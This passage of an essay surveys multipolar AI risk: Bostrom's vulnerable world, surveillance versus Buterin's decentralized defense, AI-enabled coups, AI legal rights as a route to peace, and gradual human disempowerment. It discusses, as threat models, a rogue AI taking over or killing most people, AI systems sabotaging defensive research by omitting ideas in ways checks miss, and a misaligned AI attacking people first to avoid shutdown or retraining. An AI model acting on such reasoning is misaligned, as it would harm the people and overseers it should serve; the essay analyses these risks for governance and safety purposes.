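Barak adds that Bostrom assumed governments had little capacity for preventive measures, whereas Covid showed that they could mobilize quickly and enforce harsh restrictions. A commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* replied that those measures worked only because the virus wasn't deadlier, and that governments spent much more on fighting the pandemic than someone would need to start one. Governments also imposed lockdowns after the virus had begun to spread, so Covid doesn't show whether they can stop a small group before it acts, which is Bostrom's concern.

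Barak's second argument, that very large attacks require disproportionately more resources, depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive, because each bomb takes another year of work and the first explosion would warn everyone. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. To prevent this, defenders would have to notice the five people during their year of preparation.

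Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same comments that about 50 experts could in principle make mirror bacteria and would most likely kill the majority of people with them. Another participant expected this to be too hard, and thought people could eventually counter the bacteria. Greenblatt accepted that American intelligence agencies might be able to stop that particular project fairly easily if they tried. But the agencies would need to know what to look for, which is easier when scientists have already described the danger in public than when an AI system has just discovered it.

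Barnett answered by asking what motive an AI system would have to destroy the world, and itself with it, instead of taking it over. A system that wants paperclips and still needs people to run the factories would therefore have a good reason to hold back. The reply was that some actors would choose destruction if they couldn't take over. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

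If few actors want destruction, defenders have fewer attacks to stop, but they get no extra warning of the attacks that remain. A system that only wants to do harm can stay silent until it attacks, whereas one that hopes to gain something has to make demands or trade with people, which gives them a chance to respond.

### Disaster and extinction

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction. An event counts if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's population.

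Barak's claim that killing everyone would be extremely hard is therefore compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis. An attack that killed 15 percent of humanity would fall far short of the top of Barak's curve of damage against effort. To reject the hypothesis, he needs his other claim, that defenders will find each danger in time.

People could probably recover from one disaster of that size. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and European civilization survived, though the population took many generations to recover. But an easy weapon would remain available after its first use. Ten disasters, each killing 15 percent of the people then alive, would leave only about 20 percent of the original population, not counting births.

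Greenblatt is fairly hopeful that people could win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, and doubts that a successful takeover would kill everyone. Greenblatt also guesses that attack would not have a large advantage over defense at the limits of technology. But defense might then require everyone to live inside the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest viruses, or exist as software.

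A disaster that people survive can still destroy the balance of power. A commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* considers a rogue AI that controls 0.1 percent of the world's resources. If it destroys 99.95 percent of its adversaries and their resources, the survivors have about 0.05 percent of the original total. The rogue then has about twice as much as everyone else combined and could outgrow them. This works only if the rogue's own share survives and it no longer depends on people for its hardware.

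## Does defense against rogue AI require central surveillance and control?

If a single attack could kill a billion people, governments would be tempted to watch everyone who might attempt one. Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds two weak. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic. Changing people's motives would help little unless it reached almost everyone. He guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of willing users a new weapon would need to cause it could be anywhere from one to thousands.

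The other two are preventive policing, which would let states stop almost any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance, which would make states cooperate even when their security is at stake. Some dangers call for both. A pandemic, for example, could start in the one country that refused to police its citizens.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag," a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can demand an explanation or send the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $1.1 trillion, or just under 1 percent of world output.

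Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning mass murder, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would then flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking people up at that ratio.

Bostrom also warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its beliefs. A world government would be a single point of failure, like any singleton. Waiting for a clear threat before building the system may not work, since it would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism." He suggests requiring several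 independent parties to agree before it can operate.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance." *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* had treated mass surveillance as his plan, but the critic who wrote it conceded that some of the wording was sloppy.

The panopticon is much better suited to stopping human attackers than rogue AI. It might catch someone assembling a virus on an AI system's instructions, but it wouldn't track the runaway freight agent, which wears no tag. A rogue AI that took over the panopticon could also use it to control people.

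### From armor to surveillance

The table lists six kinds of defense, from least to most central.

| Measure | Threat it addresses | What someone has to observe | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening targets, such as software and indoor air | Break-ins and infections, whoever causes them | Very little about people | A supplier could hide a back door in equipment that everyone installs |
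| Screening a few dangerous inputs, such as synthetic DNA | Pathogens made from ordered parts | Who orders what | Officials could block a rival's research or leak its secrets |
| Identity checks for powerful models | People who misuse a company's model | Who the users are, and often what they ask | Companies or governments could spy on users or shut out opponents |
| Tracking large stocks of AI chips | Secret training and very large rogue deployments | Chip factories, sales and data centers | Whoever runs the register could cut off a rival country |
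| Licensing developers | Unsafe systems from known developers | Training, tests and security | Officials could favor friendly companies and exempt their own military |
| Watching everyone | Small groups preparing an attack | Nearly everything people do | A government could make itself impossible to remove |

Chip tracking is probably the most useful of these against a rogue frontier model, which needs many advanced chips to run at scale. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. They accept that people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt that this would make the register ineffective for governing the most powerful models.

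The gap matters more in biology, where a weaker model on a few chips might give an attacker enough help. For that threat, Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who do certain experiments. These measures involve monitoring thousands of laboratories instead of billions of people, but they protect only against dangers someone has foreseen.

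### Buterin's decentralized defense

Vitalik Buterin has the best-known program for avoiding central control. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he called it d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that favor defense without giving central authorities more power. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that these two aims support each other. Freedom lasts longer where defense is easy, he writes, because people who are easy to attack end up under whoever is strong enough to protect them.

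He distrusts central protectors partly because they can cause disasters themselves. He notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, yet governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

*My response to AI 2027* argues that defenses should mostly protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting down attackers. For airborne disease, Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, reducing measles from 15 new infections per case to about 0.8. Without the testing, each case would still infect 2.5 people and the outbreak would grow, so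 this defense depends partly on knowing who is ill. Buterin would let people test themselves and use cryptography to hide their identities in any shared data.

To protect people against persuasion, he would give them AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them, starting with politicians, officials and others who make crucial decisions.

The objection Buterin found most convincing was that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before people could build these defenses. In reply, he proposed two ways to slow dangerous AI. The first is legal liability for users, for companies that offer AI services, and for developers. He would also consider holding owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks. This would give every cloud provider a reason to keep intruders out, but it could also ruin a small hospital that had done its best to secure its equipment.

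The second is a "soft pause," for use if liability isn't enough. Large-scale AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would cover every such chip, so nobody could exempt an army or switch off only one country's chips. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

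A soft pause would also switch off the defenders' AI. Suppose defenders have 50 times as much compute as a rogue AI, and the pause stops 99 percent of their chips but only 90 percent of the rogue's, because the rogue has moved partly onto consumer machines. The defenders' lead falls to 5 to 1. Buterin thinks such a cut in compute could still decide a fast-moving fight in people's favor, which is plausible if they can fight without much AI. Any one of the three signing bodies could also threaten to withhold its signature.

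Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

### Can people trust AI to build the armor?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, discusses Buterin's program in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that armor is better when available, but points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armor. He thinks the most powerful AI systems at any time must be aligned, even if weaker ones aren't. In his scenario, nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone, so people have no loyal assistants to protect them.

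Another commenter adds that AI would develop the defenses, so if the best systems were working together against people, they could fail to invent the defenses that would stop them, or supply poor ones.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests a way to catch this. The developer asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replies that people would not agree on which omissions were suspicious. Many people have ideas for making OpenAI more accountable, he says, but they don't conclude that the company is evil when it ignores them. Davidson's check also can't detect that the AI left out an idea if no human expert would have thought of it.

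Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far behind the defenders can be. Kokotajlo fears that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lag may be fine, because staging a takeover and building physical infrastructure could take years. If he is right, having several developers helps, since one that solved alignment could protect people from the others' failures.

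Kokotajlo nevertheless agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI is dangerous. He wants countries to regulate AI development together, with power shared roughly as in the UN Security Council. A commenter objects that each of the council's five permanent members can veto anything that threatens its interests.

### Who controls the defenders?

Defenses against a rogue AI could help a person seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or police later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

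A national AI defense system would need access to government networks and permission to act within seconds. Someone planning a coup would want the same access and permission. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

Barak doubts that refusals will be enough. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that an AI inside a classified facility can't talk to a neighbor or read the news, so it may not recognize that its task is part of a power grab. Barak also doesn't want AI systems leaking secrets on their own judgment. The AI's isolation is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but an AI could still recognize a blatant power grab, such as an order to arrest the legislature.

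He describes a conflict between control and distribution. Restricting access to powerful models and the research behind them makes misuse harder but concentrates power, while spreading them widely does the reverse. He wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at measurable risks.

His main safeguard is to give strong AI to the people who oversee the government. Courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, so they may not be able to keep up with it. An AI monitor can read every document, which stops officials from burying evidence in paperwork. Its owner can also erase its memory afterward, so an agency could show it secrets that no outside inspector would get to see. But whoever writes the monitor's instructions decides what it reports, so the oversight body would have to control its own monitor.

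In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes some legal protections. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch that judges control, and police could not use fully autonomous weapons at all. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

### Who should get the strongest models?

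Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, is an example of this trade-off. The chosen defenders could fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model, but this advantage was bound to be temporary because open-weight models follow within months. Anthropic, a private company, also decided who would get protection first.

Mills reported in November that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further and keep future frontier models for internal use. Barak had argued against this in July. A company's internal uses include training the next model, which he considers one of the riskiest uses. If the safeguards are good enough for that, he thinks, the company should also be able to make a version safe for the public.

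Releasing a model to the public gives a larger number of dangerous people access to it than keeping it inside a company does. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, a model with a billion users would have 1,000 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. Restricted release can therefore prevent much misuse, but it doesn't stop the model itself from going rogue inside the company.

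Barak would again use monitoring as well as refusals against dangerous users. A North Korean intelligence officer might be willing to risk a refusal from an American model, but not the exposure of a whole plan. The company would have to keep records of what users ask, but Barak would let only AI monitors read them, under strict rules about what they may report.

He also warns that secrecy could lead to conflict. In one of his scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government bars the general release of new models. AI companies and security agencies keep using them, rumors spread about what they can do, and China starts a secret project. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. The scenario is speculative, but it combines hidden strength with a rapid shift in power, the two conditions that make a deal hardest in Fearon's model.

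### Current proposals

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
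- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain hopes to reach agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Its AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

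The Compact would mainly watch developers, not the public. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and the members include the United States, China and Russia. Despite pressure from Parliament, Britain will wait for international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In the meantime, a separate cybersecurity bill would strengthen defenses by bringing data centers under stricter rules and requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

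California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to be more open about safety. In June, Amodei called for binding federal rules modeled on aviation. Government-approved testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers involving computer security, biology, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei also wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Buterin prefers limits that apply equally to everyone, because he thinks one side's attempt to dominate could both start an arms race and concentrate power.

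In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was weaker than Amodei's June proposal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), testers would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The court requirement would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it could also delay action until a dangerous model had copied itself elsewhere.

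## If AI powers balance each other, are people protected or left out?

Even if no AI system ever rules the others, people could still end up with little power. Suppose people own 90 percent of the world's wealth, and ten AI systems that act for themselves own 1 percent each. If human wealth grows by 3 percent a year and AI wealth by 20 percent, after 30 years people will own about 8 percent and each AI system about 9 percent. The AI systems will still be balanced against one another, and people will be more than twice as rich as before, but all people together will own less than any single AI system.

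People could also lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If rival trading systems kept disrupting food deliveries, people would lose some control over what they eat, even though no AI had gained that control. A balance of power that stops one AI system from dictating everyone's goals may therefore still leave people unable to achieve their own.

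### Would AI systems keep human law?

Barnett accepts that people may become relatively powerless, but he expects them to keep substantial legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth. He thinks AI systems will trade and compromise under laws that develop from today's. The same laws that protect an AI system's factories would then also protect a retired teacher's house and pension.

AI systems with different goals would need such laws to protect them from one another, as *Against Coercion* (2026) argues in proposing that AI systems legally own their weights and the computing power they run on. Systems that joined forces to rob people would also have to coexist afterward with partners that had shown they were willing to rob the weak.

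However, AI systems could keep property law for themselves and stop applying it to people. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1823, when it ruled that Native American nations could live on their land but could not sell it to private buyers, while settlers could buy and sell land freely. One reply to Barnett adds that people who gain enough power sometimes overturn the laws that bound them, as the Roman general Sulla did by force.

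A powerful AI might have a use for people's land or electricity even if, as Barnett argues, attacking harmless people would hardly make it safer. And if people are too weak to matter, other AI systems have little reason to defend them.

People would fare better if many AI systems kept working for them. If five of the ten AI systems in the example faithfully served human owners, people would really control 54 percent of the world's wealth after 30 years, instead of 8 percent. How much this helped most people would depend on who the owners were.

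### Turning war into trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a game, with illustrative payoffs, between people and a misaligned AI of roughly human ability. In this game, attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side. The law now treats AI as property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it, which gives the AI a reason to attack first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
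|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. A law against switching the AI off probably wouldn't help either. Whatever the AI gained from the law, people would lose, so the AI would expect them to repeal it eventually.

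Salib and Goldstein would instead let the AI own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as companies can. It could then trade people a vaccine for computing power, for example. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but courts can enforce deals this small, and the two sides can keep making them. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

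This calculation treats distant gains as equal to immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades will do. If a side values each trade a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 ÷ d.

With a discount of 1 percent per trade, that is only 300. To exceed 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per trade. But if the two sides trade 1,000 times a year, 0.06 percent per trade comes to about 45 percent a year, so even a fairly impatient AI would choose peace. How much people and AI systems can gain from each other each year therefore matters a great deal.

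Peace also depends on what each side expects. Even when trade is available, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Saklakov proves, in a different model, that no stable peace is possible if an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, because people who know this will try to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

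Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could build replacements for its trading partners, as AI systems might be able to do.

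The game also treats all AI systems as a single player. If there are several, a system that attacks people destroys the others' customers and suppliers, which gives the others a reason to step in. That reason may be weak, because an AI system that gains 3 from each trade with people and 300 from each trade with the attacker is unlikely to start a war on people's behalf.

### What people could still sell

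People can trade only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to offer long after AI systems become better at every job. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its servers, so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

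Economists call this comparative advantage. It can make trade worthwhile for both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Suppose steering a repair robot would use computing power worth $100 to the AI. The AI will then pay a person up to $100 for the repair. If computing gets cheaper and the same amount is worth only 50 cents, the AI will pay at most 50 cents. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in America fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and trucks made most of their work worth less than their feed.

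Salib and Goldstein accept that human labor could lose its value, and they think this depends on what AI systems are short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system short of chips can gain by hiring people. But a system short of energy would have a reason to seize the world's power supply, which people do need, and "let humans starve in the dark." Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage instead, perhaps by building fusion reactors. People could also sell land and other resources, but only until those ran out.

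### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system attacked them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. If AI takes over people's roles in them, that reason disappears.

Companies that replace workers with AI cut their costs, and their competitors have to do the same. Wages fall, so workers have less to spend. Companies then make fewer things for people and more for the businesses and AI systems that still have money. Investors also put their money into serving those customers, which leaves even less work for people.

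Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, and citizens have used that dependence to demand a say in government. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for policing and administration can more safely ignore its citizens.

AI can also change which ideas survive in a culture. Ideas have had to spread through people, so those that badly harmed their believers often died out. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and talk to them for much of the day, ideas can spread without benefiting anyone.

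Each change also makes the others harder to reverse. Workers who lost their wages could normally vote to tax AI companies. But a government that depended on those companies' taxes would fear driving them abroad, and the companies could pay for lobbyists and for media that made voters less eager to tax them. This could all happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted and each owner's decision made sense at the time.

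Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers often have little need to please taxpayers. Norway is a reassuring exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has saved much of the oil money in a public fund now worth over $300,000 per resident. Good institutions can evidently survive when a government needs less of its citizens' money, but Norway still needs its citizens to run its offices and serve in its army.

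They also compare people to Britain's landed aristocracy. Many landowners stayed rich long after industry had overtaken farming, but they gradually lost political power, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. People could similarly remain comfortable while AI systems made the decisions.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when people were ever in control, and sees no reason why AI shouldn't be fairly decentralized, with plenty of human owners. Nobody has ever steered the whole economy, but workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, and people would lose these powers if nobody needed their work.

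*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts in which people lose power gradually assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted. If failing governments could no longer protect chip factories and power plants, progress might stall. That would slow the loss of human influence, but through government failures that hardly anyone would welcome.

### Companies that nobody can stop

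*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a story with a worse ending. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another and use robots to build almost anything. Within a few years, most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

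At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. This also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business and then loosen them. By the time people realize that the companies' real objectives don't include human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies are too well defended to shut down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which machines can do without.

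Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first; in another, engineers do; and in the third, banks keep up by automating themselves. All three end the same way because competition drives the process. If one company drops out, another takes its place, so repairing or switching off any one system isn't enough to stop it.

In Critch's story, companies destroy their own shareholders' air and water partly because their AI systems aren't fully aligned, having learned whatever made companies productive. But aligned systems could also do great damage if each served only its own owners. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn $1 million for its owners by doing $10 million of damage to farmland, and the 1,000 groups of owners share the damage equally. Each company's own owners bear only $10,000 of the damage it does, so it goes ahead. If all 1,000 companies do the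 same, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $10 million.

The owners would all be better off with a ban, and good AI advisers would tell them so. Governments have cooperated like this before, as when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Cooperation is harder when the gains are much larger and any country that stays out can attract the business. Critch would give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people out and also reduce the pressure to compete.

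### The weak among the strong

People living among balanced AI powers would be in a position that weak states have been in before. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and dividing Polish land let all three expand without fighting one another.

Poland was too weak to resist. Any member of its parliament could block a law, and its neighbors bribed members to do so. A settlement of 1717 had limited its army to 24,000 men, while Prussia alone had well over 100,000. Poland finally abolished the veto in 1791, a year after allying with Prussia. Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more of Poland. After a third partition in 1795, there was no independent Polish state for 123 years.

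Rivalry among balanced powers seems to have sped up the conquest of Africa. The European great powers fought no wars with one another between 1871 and 1914. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, 14 governments agreed on rules for claiming African coasts, with no African ruler present. Each government feared that a rival would take any territory it left unclaimed. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914.

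Some weak states survived. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and both empires found it useful as a buffer. In 1896 they agreed to keep their armies out of its central river basin, though Siam had to give up large territories around it. Belgium had a stronger guarantee, because Britain didn't want a rival to hold the coast across the Channel. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

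Ethiopia relied more on its own strength. Its emperor, Menelik II, bought modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italy, and in 1896 his army of roughly 100,000 defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. This weak state still gained from having several strong powers around it, because they competed to sell it weapons.

Siam's usefulness protected it because other countries benefited from its independence. The people of the Congo were useful for collecting rubber, and King Leopold II's agents forced them to do it by taking hostages and killing people. Millions may have died. Comparative advantage could therefore be poor protection for people who can't refuse an offer. Allies are also unreliable if they can gain more by joining the attacker, as Prussia did.

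These cases are too few to estimate the odds. The strong parties were also all human, and some of their own citizens eventually objected to what they did. A campaign in Britain and elsewhere helped to end Leopold's rule in the Congo. People would have to hope that some AI systems would object in a similar way, or build them to do so.

### Keeping a place in the bargain

If people owned shares in the AI companies, their wealth would grow as fast as the AI economy rather than at the 3 percent in the opening example. But the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the stock that households hold, so most people would need something like Norway's public fund to share in that growth.

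Critics can reply that the safety of property depends on whoever protects it. Salib and Goldstein mention that Portuguese inquisitors singled out wealthy Jewish merchants to take their money. They also point out that foreigners today usually keep their property even though they can't vote, because governments want their business. That incentive protects only people whose business someone wants.

Voters could force a government to share the gains if officials, police and AI systems obey the result. Human votes would count for little if AI systems could also vote and make unlimited copies of themselves. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AI, but they think humans would be less safe if AI systems had the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. Kulveit and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that AI could weaken voting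 by shaping what people believe and by making the government less dependent on voters.

Loyal AI delegates could help with this. One could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell its owner what the bill would change. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates as one remedy, but they would have to be reliably aligned. A delegate would probably also be limited by the computing power its owner could afford. Owners who insisted on approving every decision would lose out to people who let their AI decide alone, so people could end up with loyal delegates but very little idea of what they were agreeing to.

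Finally, someone has to enforce the law. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that people will no longer be able to enforce a bargain with AI once it surpasses them. It adds that the conditions for a bargain don't exist yet, partly because developers can't tell what their systems want and the systems have no way to respond if people break their word. With several AI powers, some could enforce the law against others, as Britain did on Belgium's behalf, but only if they expected to lose something when people lost their rights.

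People could also keep some ability to resist. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that, if AI systems took over, would destroy resources they value. This might deter an attack, but a false alarm could be disastrous, and a capable AI might disable the dead hand first.

All these protections are easier to set up while AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity. Poland, by comparison, waited 19 years after the first partition to reform its constitution, and Russia treated the reform as a reason to invade.
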